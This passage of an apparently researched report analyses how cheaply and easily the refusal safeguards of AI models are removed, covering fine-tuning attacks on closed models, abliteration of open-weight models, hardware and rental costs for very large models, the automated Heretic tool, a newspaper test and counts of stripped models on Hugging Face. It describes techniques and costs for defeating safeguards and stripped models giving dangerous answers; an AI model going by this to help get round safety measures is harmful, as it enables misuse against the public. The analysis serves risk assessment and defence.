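Murphy and colleagues tested the most capable models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then offered for fine-tuning, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Their strongest attack scored close to the maximum on nearly every model in a standard test of 60 harmful requests, which rates answers for willingness, detail and credibility. OpenAI was screening customers' training data at the time, as was Amazon, whose service offered Anthropic's model, but Google's service for businesses was not.

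Screening can be much stricter than it was in the first of these studies. Qi and colleagues ran their 100 harmful examples through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. The fine-tuning service's own screen flagged none. GPT-4, which they used as a judge, gave all 100 the highest harmfulness score. A provider could therefore have caught this dataset with tools it already had, although stricter screening means inspecting customers' private data more closely. FAR.AI's later results show that screening had not solved the problem by 2025.

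A provider can also add examples of safe behaviour to the training data. When Qi and colleagues added 100 of them to the 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. This was still well above the original model's 1.8%.

After training, the provider can test the model before letting the customer use it. An attacker who loses the account also loses the model and has to pay for another one, if the provider accepts them as a customer again. The $50 therefore buys much less than it would with an open-weight model, which nobody can take back. But the provider runs the model, so the attacker needs no hardware and may get access to a more capable model than any they could download.

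### Do newer models cost more to strip?

Murphy and colleagues found that several closed models seemed easier to strip of their safeguards than older ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, was much more susceptible than Gemini 1.5 Flash. The newest models they tested date from 2025, so the comparison doesn't cover the models that companies sell now.

There is good evidence that the simplest form of abliteration has become less reliable on open-weight models. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) found that removing a single direction suppressed refusal in the smaller Qwen 3 models, but not in those with 8 billion parameters or more. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that the single-direction method was less reliable on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, than it had been on ordinary chat models. The reasoning models'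 scores on harmless reasoning tests also typically fell by 5% to 30%.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b resisted the method almost completely. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), one version of the edit overturned 4% of the model's refusals and another overturned none. A third removed refusal in 88% of cases, but only by making the model incoherent. Yet the same model is among the 15 that Microsoft stripped of their safeguards by training on one request. An attacker who tried only the simplest edit might wrongly conclude that gpt-oss-20b was well protected.

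*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* compares older and newer releases more systematically. In its four main pairs, the newer model came out 9 to 23 months after the older one. A fifth pair consists of two small Qwen models. The change in refusals between releases varied widely with the method. An attacker can try several methods and keep the best result, so the most relevant figure is the lowest refusal rate any method achieved on each model.

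| Older and newer release | Refusals before editing | Refusals after the most successful edit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | 77%, 90% | 3.9%, 14.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | 88%, 89% | 26.6%, 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | 83%, 84% | 3.6%, 10.8% |
| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | 56%, 74% | 3.7%, 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | 72%, 88% | 4.7%, 18.0% |

On this measure, the newer release kept 7 to 13 percentage points more refusals in three pairs, about the same in the Mistral pair, and 26 points fewer in the Gemma pair. Chance could explain most of these changes. Judging from the study's repeated runs, the difference between two separate edits has a standard deviation of about 13 points, and only the Gemma change is as large as two standard deviations.

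The answer also depends on what the attacker asks for. With methods that remove directions, the newer Gemma model kept more refusals than the older one on requests for malicious code, by 49 points, but fewer on the study's other harmful requests, by 7 points. An automatic judge counted the refusals in all these tests, and nobody had checked its accuracy on edited models against human judgments.

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* used the same limited search to strip every model. It also tested eight stripped models published by other people, and four of them refused fewer harmful requests than the study's own best version of the same original. One edit of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of harmful requests, compared with 14.0% for the study's best, and one of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7%, compared with 10.8%. Average scores for general ability stayed within a percentage point of the originals. Both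 edits also refused less than the study's best versions of the older Qwen and OLMo models, so the newer models in those two families may have seemed harder to strip only because the study's search was so limited.

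## Is hardware still a barrier for the largest models?

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It is 40 times the size of the 70-billion-parameter model that costs about a dollar in computing to fine-tune. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes it as the first open model of its size and puts its performance just behind that of the best closed models. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in October Moonshot announced a successor, K3.1 Pro, and promised its weights for 4 November. K3.1 Pro has the same number of parameters as K3, and Microsoft was offering it to cloud customers by 10 November (Microsoft, 2026).

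Ordinary home computers can't run models like these. Hardware is a much weaker barrier for someone who can spend a few hundred dollars on rented machines, and it could disappear for everyone else if someone with enough hardware sold access to a copy with its safeguards removed.

### Why memory runs out first

K3 divides most of its parameters among 896 groups, called experts, and uses 16 of them for each token. Only 104.2 billion parameters are active at a time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Moonshot AI releases weights for Kimi-K3*. By the standard formula, fine-tuning on one million tokens would therefore take 6 × 104.2 billion × 1 million ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, only 1.5 times the computation needed for the 70-billion-parameter model. This would take one H100 about 26 minutes and cost $1.28 at the November 2026 rental rate.

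But no single H100 could do this work. The next token may need any of the 896 experts, so the machine has to keep all of them within reach. Moonshot publishes most of the weights at 4 bits, or half a byte, each:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill at least 18 of them. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, gives the size of the actual download as 1.56 terabytes, which would fill 20. The difference probably comes from parts of the model stored at higher precision and the scaling factors that 4-bit formats keep alongside the weights.

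Without quantisation, the hardware barrier would be much higher. Moonshot's first trillion-parameter model, Kimi K2, took up about a terabyte in July 2025. A 4-bit version released that November took up 594 gigabytes. K3 has 2.8 times as many parameters as the original K2 but takes up only about one and a half times the space.

A computer with too little memory can also read the experts from its drive as it needs them, but this is very slow. K3 needs about 52 gigabytes of weights for each token. A fast home drive reads roughly 7 gigabytes per second, so a token would take more than seven seconds and an answer of 1,000 tokens about two hours. Keeping part of the model in memory speeds this up. Willison reports that a hobbyist ran a trillion-parameter Kimi model this way on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory, at about 1.7 tokens per second, or about ten minutes for 1,000 tokens.

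More expensive home equipment does better. Another developer ran a trillion-parameter Kimi model at 15 tokens per second on two desktop computers that each cost about $10,000 and had 512 gigabytes of memory. K3 would need four of them and would probably run at a third of the speed or less, because it uses three times as many parameters per token. A patient hobbyist with $40,000 might therefore be able to run K3 at home, but fine-tuning it would be harder.

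### How much memory LoRA saves

Full fine-tuning of K3 takes far more memory than any home machine has. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for the latest calculation of how it should change, and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that steady the training. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it would need about 45 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 560 H100s.

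LoRA avoids most of this because the original weights stay fixed, so only the add-on needs 16 bytes per parameter. Fireworks AI, which runs and trains open-weight models for customers, describes such add-ons in *Make Kimi K3 Yours* as only megabytes in size. A 500-megabyte add-on, for example, would have 250 million parameters at 16 bits each, and training them would need 4 gigabytes, compared with 1.56 terabytes for the model itself.

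| What has to fit in memory | Memory | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| K3's weights at 4 bits each | 1.4 terabytes | 18 |
| K3's weights as published | 1.56 terabytes | 20 |
| Published weights and a LoRA add-on in training | 1.56 terabytes, plus working memory | More than 20 |
| K3's weights at 16 bits each | 5.6 terabytes | 70 |
| Full fine-tuning | 45 terabytes | 560 |

Except for the download size, these figures are estimates, not measurements from any study. The working memory depends on how much text the model processes at once. Training software that cannot handle 4-bit weights would have to expand them to 16 bits first, and even LoRA would then need at least 70 processors.

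### Buying, renting or using a service

Cloud companies usually rent out H100s in machines of eight. Three machines have 1.92 terabytes of memory, enough for K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights with some to spare. At $2.95 per H100 per hour, the three cost $70.80 an hour. Much of the bill may come from preparation. Copying the weights over a connection of one gigabit per second takes three and a half hours, which would add about $245 if the H100s sat idle, although many data centres have faster connections.

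A single machine with newer processors may be enough. *Kimi K3*, a guide from vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, gives a minimum of eight Nvidia GB300 processors or eight AMD MI350X or MI355X processors. Each processor has 288 gigabytes of memory, so eight have 2.3 terabytes.

Buying GPUs makes little sense for a short job. H100s commonly sell for $25,000 to $40,000, so 24 of them would cost $600,000 to $960,000, not counting the rest of the machine, electricity and cooling. Even the lower price would pay for almost a year of continuous rental. An attacker might still prefer to buy to avoid a cloud company's records, but few people who could afford this would need to strip a model themselves.

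The third option is a service that does the training on its own computers. When Fireworks AI introduced such a service for K3, it put the price of a small training run at about $65. The run processed 860,000 training tokens and took 30 to 60 minutes. It used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and learns from their scores, and the price included writing those answers. Only approved customers had access at the time.

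These services are cheap because customers share the hardware. The provider keeps one copy of the original weights in memory and trains many customers' add-ons on top of it. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) compares the rates of one such service, run by Thinking Machines. From mid-July 2026, it charged $4.84 per million training tokens for a trillion-parameter Kimi model and $0.44 for a model with 8 billion parameters. The larger model has 125 times as many parameters but costs only 11 times as much to train, because the price depends on how many parameters are active for each token.

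Huynh calculates that renting an A100 at $1.30 per hour would cut the cost for the small model to about $0.09 per million tokens. But Huynh recommends the service for the largest mixture-of-experts models, because customers would otherwise have to spread the training over several machines and handle failures themselves. This recommendation is more credible because Huynh's own company rents out processors.

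Bills from actual research are similarly low. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) used the Thinking Machines service to make models with 4 billion to 30 billion parameters safer, partly by training them not to give in to users who insisted on a wrong answer. Most of their LoRA runs cost between $1.50 and $17. For the experiments on giving in to users, training cost $59 and testing another $47. The totals cover only the runs that went into the paper, not any that were discarded.

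Customers no longer have to assemble hundreds of processors even for full fine-tuning, because Together AI, another cloud company, offers both full fine-tuning and LoRA for Kimi models.

| Way to get the hardware for K3 | Price | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Buy 24 H100s | $600,000 to $960,000 | Processors only |
| Buy four large desktop computers | About $40,000 | Slow running at home, by estimate |
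| Rent 24 H100s | $70.80 per hour | Training or running |
| Use a training service | About $65 | One small, harmless run |

The $65 and the research bills indicate the scale of the cost, but nobody spent that money on stripping a model. A training service can stop an attacker in the same ways as the provider of a closed model, but closing the account achieves less because the original weights are public, and a customer who has already downloaded the add-on can use it on any other copy of the model. The best time for the company to intervene is therefore before or during training. The published prices don't indicate how carefully the companies check.

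### Stripping once and running every day

Renting 24 H100s to run a stripped K3 for one hour costs an attacker slightly more than the $65 training run. A day costs $1,700 and a month about $51,700.

Running a small model can also cost more than stripping its safeguards, though both amounts are trivial. A home graphics card that draws 300 watts for two hours a day uses 18 kilowatt-hours in a month, which costs about $3 at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. Stripping an 8-billion-parameter model cost under 50 cents in Volkov's study.

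Ordinary users of K3 pay far less than $1,700 a day because they share the machines. Moonshot AI charged $15 per million tokens of output when it launched the model. At that price, somebody who asks for 100 answers of 2,000 tokens every day would pay $3 a day, plus a smaller charge for the questions. A private machine would have to generate 4.7 million tokens per hour, or 1,300 per second, to match that price, which is far more text than one person can use.

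Prices have since come down. *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a price comparison from October, lists 26 companies that run K3, the cheapest charging $9 per million tokens of output. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developer forum, gives Moonshot's price for the successor as $10. These prices are for the ordinary models, so they help an attacker who needs a stripped one only if a company agrees to run it.

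Serving the model to the public takes more hardware than the minimum needed to run it. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 processors, because large groups of connected processors run the model more efficiently. At the H100 rate, 64 would cost $189 per hour. Moonshot itself ran short of computing power. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that the company stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3.

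But an attacker doesn't need to run the machine all day. Three hours cost $212, plus the charge for the time it takes to load the model. That would put off someone who is just curious, but probably not a criminal group that expects to make money from the answers. One session a week would cost about $11,000 a year.

### Are larger models harder to edit?

Abliteration may be less reliable on the largest models because their internal structure differs from that of the models it was developed on. In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, Shi, Chen and Shen (2026) tested it on a mixture-of-experts model with 320 billion parameters. The usual edit ran without an error message but removed less than a tenth as many refusals as an adapted version. The adapted version lowered refusal rates by 41 to 89 percentage points on seven sets of harmful requests, with no detectable loss of ability.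 Some refusals, mostly of requests involving violence, sexual content and hate, remained after every edit the team tried.

This suggests that a large model's structure can stop someone who relies on a standard tool. It is weaker evidence that large models are inherently resistant, because the same team removed most of the refusals after adapting the method.

*Not All Refusals Are Equal* found no clear link between a model's size and its resistance to edits that remove refusals. The type of safety training and the model's structure predicted an edit's effect better than the number of parameters did. Two models, Mistral-Large and GLM 4.7, resisted at every strength tested. But edits worked on Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. The team, from a security company, wanted K2 to stop refusing requests about cyberattacks but keep its other safeguards. On the team's own test, refusals of such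 requests fell from 100% to 7%, while the model still refused every request for explicit content.

The effect was smaller on standard sets of requests, where refusals on cybercrime fell from 88% to 51%. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* also counted refusals by looking for typical phrases, so it could miss refusals worded unusually. Its results for K2 are little evidence of how hard a full removal would be, because the team did not attempt one. Other people evidently managed it, since the paper mentions public versions of K2 that refuse only 0% to 20% of requests.

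Size does make failed attempts more expensive. An attacker who needs 20 attempts would spend about $1,400 if each takes an hour on the 24 H100s. For an 8-billion-parameter model, 20 attempts of 15 minutes on one H100 would cost about $15. The machine in *Not All Refusals Are Equal* had 1.1 terabytes of memory, which was enough for K2 but would be too small for K3.

### One operator could serve many users

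The case for treating size as a safeguard is that very few people can run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. A teenager with a gaming computer can't do it, and renting the hardware costs money and leaves records. As long as everyone has to run their own copy, these obstacles exclude most people who might misuse the model on impulse.

The counter-argument is that size is only a logistical problem, which one operator with enough hardware could solve for everyone by stripping the model and selling access over the internet, perhaps from a country that is unlikely to intervene. Customers would need no more equipment than they do for an ordinary chatbot. If the machine could keep up with requests from 1,000 subscribers, the $51,700 monthly rent would come to about $52 each.

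Many companies already have the hardware. Willison counted seven offering the ordinary K3 on the day Moonshot released the weights, and by October there were 26. The licence requires large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, which may give Moonshot some influence over how they run the model, but an illegal operator would ignore the licence.

It is unclear whether anyone sells access to a stripped model of K3's size. The 26 companies show that the ordinary model is easy to host, but they might not accept a stripped copy. The public stripped versions of K2 are better evidence, because people have already stripped a trillion-parameter model and given it away. But anyone who downloads one still needs a machine that can run it, and a hosted service would remove that last requirement.

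Unlike a file on a home computer, such a service would need a data centre, a way to take payments and a public address, and the authorities can put pressure on any of these. The operator can also read what customers ask, which should worry anyone planning a serious crime. A model's size therefore offers some protection even after a stripped copy exists, but only if cloud companies check what their customers run.

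### Smaller models catch up

An attacker may not need the largest model. In Volkov's comparison, a model with 8 billion parameters matched the general-knowledge scores of a 65-billion-parameter model from little more than a year earlier. At 4 bits per weight, a 24-gigabyte graphics card can hold a model with about 40 billion parameters, with some memory to spare. K3 is 70 times that size. If the size needed for a given level of ability kept shrinking eightfold every 14 months or so, a model that fits on such a card would reach K3's level in a little over two years. This is a very rough extrapolation from scores on a single test, and the size needed for long tasks such as writing complex software may shrink more slowly than the size needed for general knowledge.

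The gap can close much sooner on narrow tasks. Together AI's *Distilling Kimi-K3.1-Pro into Qwen3.8-27B* describes how the company trained a model with 27 billion parameters on K3.1 Pro's translations into Lao. Before this training, the small model answered in Thai when asked for Lao. Afterwards it reached 93% of the large model's score, with about a hundredth of the parameters. This result for one language doesn't show that a small model could learn everything K3.1 Pro can do.

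The largest models are also growing, so someone who wants the best open-weight model may always need a data centre. But the hardware barrier to any particular level of ability is temporary. A dangerous ability that requires K3 today may require only a good graphics card in a few years.

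## How much skill does it take now?

Once someone owns or can rent a machine that fits the model, the remaining obstacle is knowing how to change it. In 2023 this took a machine-learning engineer, who put together a set of examples and trained the model on them. By 2024 a programmer could do it by following a public tutorial on abliteration. Since November 2025 people with much less experience have been able to use Heretic, a free program that searches for a good edit automatically.

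| | Engineer who fine-tunes (2023) | Programmer who follows a tutorial (2024) | User of an automated tool (from November 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has to understand | How training works and how it can damage a model | How to run and adapt other people's code, and roughly what the edit does | How to install a program, and which models fit in the computer's memory |
| Has to choose | The model, the examples and the training settings | The model, where to edit it and how strongly | The model, and which of the tool's results to keep |
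| Has to check | Whether the training worked, which refusals remain and whether the answers are still good | Which refusals remain and whether the answers are still good | The same, with the tool's own scores as a guide |

### From engineer to user

Much of the engineer's work was preparation and testing. Lermen and colleagues generated training data and wrote a new test as well as running the training. Noam Schwartz, the chief executive of the AI security company Alice, said that removing safeguards used to be a job for a senior data scientist at a leading lab, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. That probably overstates the skill needed even in 2023. Qi and colleagues removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards that year with ten examples, and OpenAI's service did the training for them. The hard part was discovering that so few examples would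 work, which others could then learn from their paper.

Abliteration needs no harmful answers to train on, but in 2024 it still took a lot of trial and error. *Heretic and the new reality of modifiable AI safety*, a blog post from March 2026, explains that programmers had to choose by hand which layers to edit and how strongly, then test the result with improvised checks. They could follow the tutorial without knowing why the method worked, but they had to recognise when it had failed.

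Choices that work on one model may also fail on another. Four of the eight larger models in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* have an internal structure that makes the usual edits incomplete. Someone who copied a tutorial's choices would see only that the model still refused, and would need to know a good deal about how these models work to find out why.

Heretic automates most of this trial and error. It tries many edits and scores each one on how many harmful requests the edited model still refuses and how far its responses to harmless requests have moved from the original's. It then looks for edits that keep both scores low. Michigan Public reports that the user only has to enter two lines of instructions and that the process can take as little as a few minutes. The user still has to pick a model their computer can run and decide how much damage to the model to accept in return for fewer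 refusals.

Schwartz said that anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 could now do this. That can only be true of small models. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights of a model with 8 billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes, about all the memory such a laptop is likely to have. The blog post describes the typical user as someone with a capable workstation, which seems more realistic.

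The tool also makes the skill tiers proposed by Tse and colleagues less distinct, because an ordinary user can now do at least a simple version of the skilled developer's job.

The expertise has partly moved from users to the people who maintain the tool. Heretic's developer, the German programmer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, found that the older methods often failed on the newest models, so he designed a new one and made it the default in version 2.0. Users got the new method without having to understand it. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* found that it handled the newer Gemma and OLMo releases better than the older methods did, but not the newer Qwen release. Each comparison rests on a single run of the new method per model.

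Weidmann died in November 2026, shortly after announcing the end of the project, according to NEWSru.co.il's *В Индии найден мертвым создатель инструмента для снятия ограничений с моделей ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language news report. The code is public, so other people can continue it. If nobody does, Heretic will probably keep working on today's models but become less reliable on new ones as developers change how they build them. Its users would then need more skill again, or a different tool.

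### The *Financial Times* test

In May 2026 the *Financial Times* used Heretic to remove the safeguards from Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta. Its report, carried by the Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, says this took less than ten minutes and required no specialist hardware. The edited model then answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison.

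The newspaper and Alice also tested a stripped version of Google's Gemma 3. It answered a question about spreading a toxic gas in a crowded room, produced code for stealing credit card details and wrote stories describing child sexual abuse.

The report doesn't give the size of the Llama model or the type of computer. A version with 70 billion parameters would not fit on most home graphics cards, even at 4 bits per weight. By the earlier estimate, an H100 would take at least six minutes to test 100 candidate edits on a model of that size, and a home computer is much slower. The newspaper may have used a smaller version, a shorter search or a rented processor. The ten minutes probably also exclude the download, since a model of that size at 16 bits per weight would take almost 19 minutes to download at one gigabit per second.

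The report also doesn't say who ran the tool, whether Alice's specialists helped, what share of harmful requests the edited model still refused, or whether anybody checked the dangerous answers for accuracy. It doesn't compare the model's general ability before and after the edit. The test is good evidence that a newspaper could quickly get a model to answer questions it used to refuse, but much weaker evidence that a beginner working alone could produce a reliable edited model.

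Kawin Ethayarajh, who researches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the newspaper that removing safeguards once took a better-informed and more persistent person but had become much easier for the average person. Weidmann said he had stripped Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. This indicates how little time a developer has before an expert strips a new model. It isn't a measure of how fast a beginner could do it, because Weidmann knew the tool better than anyone.

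Some evidence suggests that people with criminal aims have heard of Heretic. Alice found a cybercrime forum where one user wanted to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommended the tool. It is not known whether the first user managed to run it.

### Weidmann's case and the companies' replies

Weidmann compared AI models to search engines. He told NPR, the American public broadcaster, that they retrieve and process information, and that criminals use them because they are tools. He objected to a handful of companies deciding what is acceptable, which he said created a "stifling intellectual climate". He also feared that if only the powerful had unrestricted models, they would keep their power permanently. He thought users should decide which limits they need. According to NEWSru.co.il, he warned the project's contributors in his last message that AI would increasingly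 shape how people see the world, so control over models would become a question of freedom of thought as well as of speech.

If a model only repeats what a search engine would find, removing its refusals adds little danger. The comparison with search engines is weaker for a model that can adapt its advice to a person's situation and correct their mistakes.

The argument about power doesn't depend on uplift, but it is a stronger argument for removing some refusals than others. A person can object to a company's limits on political or sexual content without wanting a model that helps with nerve agents. Developers can also remove refusals selectively, as the security company that edited Kimi K2 did when it tried to remove only the refusals about cyberattacks. Weidmann could have replied that somebody would still have to decide which refusals to keep, and that he wanted the user to decide. The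 disagreement is therefore mainly about whether any risk is serious enough to justify taking that choice away from users who mean no harm.

Even people who worry about stripped models see legitimate uses for them. Schwartz mentioned catching criminals and researching computer security. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, said police might use a stripped model to simulate possible attacks.

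Google told the *Financial Times* that abliteration was a known technical problem for all open models, and that it tested its own models rigorously before release. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said that it assesses what its open models can do and withholds any it considers a catastrophic risk, unless it can reduce the danger enough. Neither Google nor the person close to Meta disputed that people can remove the safeguards. Both described a process in which the company judges before release whether a model is too dangerous to publish. That judgement is useful only if the company considers what the model could do without its safeguards.

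GitHub, which hosts Heretic's code, said it bans content that directly supports illegal attacks or malware campaigns. It allows source code that people could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value and helps security researchers. By this standard, a general tool for editing models is likely to stay on the site. Alice had not told Google, Meta or GitHub about its findings before it gave them to the newspaper.

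### How the tool counts refusals

Heretic counts refusals by searching the first 100 tokens of each answer for typical refusal phrases. This is fast and needs no second model, but it can miss answers that avoid the request without using any of the phrases, and it can count answers as refusals when the model apologises and then helps anyway.

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* compares these counts with classifications by WildGuard, a language model trained to recognise refusals, on answers from 42 edited models. The two methods' average refusal rates differed by only half a percentage point, but for individual models the typical difference was 7 points, in either direction. If a user's tool reports a refusal rate of 10%, the model could easily be refusing 3% or 17% of requests.

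Searching the whole answer for refusal phrases made the measured refusal rate less accurate. The rate was 8.4 percentage points higher than WildGuard's, mainly because of phrases after the first 100 tokens. Many answers with these later phrases presumably gave the requested help and added a warning.

Agreement on individual answers also fell after editing. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

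κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If two judges each mark 5 out of 100 answers as refusals, but never the same ones, they agree on 90 answers. Chance alone would produce about 90.5 agreements, so kappa is slightly below zero. In the main comparison, kappa between the phrase count and WildGuard was 0.73 for the original models and 0.40 for the edited ones. Part of the fall may be statistical, since kappa tends to be low when nearly all answers belong to one category, but two AI judges still had a kappa of 0.82 with each other.

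WildGuard makes mistakes too. In an earlier study that the paper reviews, its kappa with human judgments (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance) was 0.61, compared with 0.37 for phrase matching and about 0.81 for language models trained specifically for the task. Another study found that phrase matching came within 6 points of GPT-4's verdicts on unedited models. Phrase matching may therefore work well on a model until somebody edits it, but Heretic users rely on it after the edit.

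One contributor to Heretic reported a much larger error. The phrase count found 3 to 5 refusals per 100 requests, while an AI judge found more than 33. Nobody has reviewed that report, and the comparison of 42 models suggests it is an extreme case.

The tool's score can also mislead someone who wants to know which models are easy to strip. With Heretic's default method, the phrase counts from the search and WildGuard's classifications on new requests ranked the older and newer models in opposite orders in three of the four main pairs. The same default settings can also produce different results. Two edits of Qwen3.8-27B made with them, one for the study and one by somebody else, refused 40.4% and 26.4% of the same harmful requests.

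Some failures are obvious. The best edit of Gemma-4-31B that the search found with one method still refused 90.1% of harmful requests, slightly more than the original's 89.3%. Someone with no technical skill would notice this after typing in a few questions. Finding out whether a model refuses 3% or 17% of harmful requests takes a large set of new requests and a reliable way to judge the answers, which is closer to a programmer's job.

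### Answers that are willing but wrong

A model that has stopped refusing may still answer badly. Heretic's second score is meant to catch damage, but it only measures how much the edit changes the first token of the answers to harmless requests, so it can miss damage that appears later in an answer or on harder tasks. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, a corrected version of one method lowered Gemma-4-31B's refusals from 40% to about 20%, but the model's average score on five tests of general ability fell by 21 points. A user who checked only refusals would have chosen the model that was worse for most purposes.

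Heretic's documentation warns that such measurements are no substitute for human evaluation, according to *Heretic and the new reality of modifiable AI safety*. The post also describes a late-2025 independent comparison of abliteration tools, which found that the damage varied by model. The comparison cautioned that standard tests may not predict how a model behaves in long conversations. In the reports the post covers, tasks requiring structured reasoning were among the most sensitive.

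Several studies reviewed in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* measured compliance and ability separately. In one, an edit raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 10% to 47%, but its score on security tasks only rose from 0.46 to 0.50. In another, coding models stripped of their safeguards complied with requests to insert security flaws into software, but their size limited how often they succeeded. A third study trained models to refuse questions on harmless subjects, where answers were easy to check, and then tested ways to get around the refusals. Some of these methods reduced accuracy by up to 92%. Not all of them changed the weights, so this figure is little guide to how much damage Heretic does, but it shows that getting around a refusal can produce a much worse answer than the model would have given if it had not refused.

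Editing can also change how a model behaves on tasks it never refused. One study found that edited models made more optimistic decisions on one such task. A user would be unlikely to notice this without giving the original and edited models the same questions and comparing the results.

A programmer can detect a general loss of ability by running public tests on the original and the edited model. Judging whether a dangerous answer is correct takes knowledge of the subject. Someone who has never worked in a laboratory may not notice an error in a chemical procedure, yet that person most needs the model's help. Computer code is easier to check because the user can run it to see whether it works, although a beginner may still miss hidden flaws.

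Developers could exploit this. One defence reviewed in the same paper lets attackers remove the refusals but makes the model give false answers to most hazardous requests. Heretic's phrase count would record these answers as successes, and only someone who knew the subject would probably find the errors. Another defence adds misleading signals to disrupt the search for a refusal direction. It reduced the success rate of a Heretic attack on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters from 88.7% to 18%. An attacker would notice that failure quickly, but would then have to understand the defence or switch to another method, such as fine-tuning.

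### Can an AI agent do the work?

An AI agent is a model that can run programs and act on the results. Heretic needs so little input that a capable agent could presumably operate it. The agent would save the user more effort on the work Heretic doesn't do, such as finding out why an edit failed, preparing data for fine-tuning or comparing the modified model with the original. It is unclear how reliably agents can do all of this without help.

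AI models can already do part of the checking. A specialised judge model agreed with human judgments at a kappa of 0.81, which suggests that it could replace much of the reading that Lermen and colleagues gave to an annotator. But a refusal is easier to recognise than a wrong answer about a specialised subject. To catch wrong answers, an agent would need to know more about the subject than the stripped model does, or have a way to test the answers. Someone who already had such an agent, and could get it to help, would have less need of the stripped model.

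## Why strip a model when stripped ones can be downloaded?

Few people who want a stripped model need to make one, or have an agent make one, because once somebody publishes a stripped model, anyone can download it. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion parameters is about 4 gigabytes and downloads in about five minutes at 100 megabits per second. Volkov stripped a model of that size for under 50 cents, which is less than a twentieth of a cent per person if 1,000 people use it.

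Most of the evidence on how many stripped models exist comes from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open-weight models. It hosted more than 3 million models of all kinds in September 2026, according to Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026).

### Originals and copies

The most detailed count is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), published in September, which covers Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. The researchers searched for 55 terms associated with stripping, some of them in Chinese or Japanese, and collected everything from 15 accounts already known for stripped models. This produced 17,727 repositories, the folders in which the site stores models and data. A language model, GPT-5, then sorted them and rejected 30% as false matches. The remaining 12,360 consisted of:

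- 3,471 original stripped models;
- 8,164 compressed copies, mostly quantised so that home computers can run them;
- 547 merges, which blend a stripped model with others; and
- 178 harmful datasets.

Nobody checked GPT-5's decisions against human judgment. The study also did not test the models, so the count doesn't show how well the stripping worked.

On average, each original had 2.4 compressed copies, but the number varied widely. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one account's 192 originals, or more than nine per original. Without that account, the average falls to 1.9.

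Producers strip models, and redistributors compress them to fit on laptops and repost them. They are mostly different people, so neither group needs the other's skills. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 producers and 1,011 redistributors, and only 24% of the producers also redistributed. Most producers (61%) published a single model. Redistribution is much more concentrated: three accounts made 52% of the copies, and the largest alone made 36%. That account takes requests from the public and has automated part of the work. Another of the three converts models of all kinds, and stripped ones are incidental among its more than 26,000 uploads. The study found no sign that redistributors coordinate with producers.

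### What Heretic added

Producers published about 89 originals a month before Heretic made stripping easier in November 2025, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. Heretic accounted for none of the originals in October, 55.5% in November and 54% in the first quarter of 2026. The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to 1,055. Just under half of Heretic's users published only one model, compared with 69% to 75% of people who used fine-tuning. One account used Heretic on 72 model families in 79 days.

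Heretic probably doesn't explain the whole increase. If it accounted for 54% of the 338, people were still producing about 155 originals a month by other methods, well above the earlier 89. Some of those may also have been made with Heretic, since 21% of all originals in the study carried no sign of the method used. But the number of models was growing long before Heretic. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 42 new models without safeguards in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025, including copies.

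An attacker needs only one good stripped model, so the extra ones matter less than you might expect from their number. They mainly offer more choice and make it more likely that somebody will strip a new release soon after it comes out.

### Ease of use mattered more than supply

10a Labs also searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that included a stripped model, recommended one or used one by default. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 each month in late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, months before Heretic's release.

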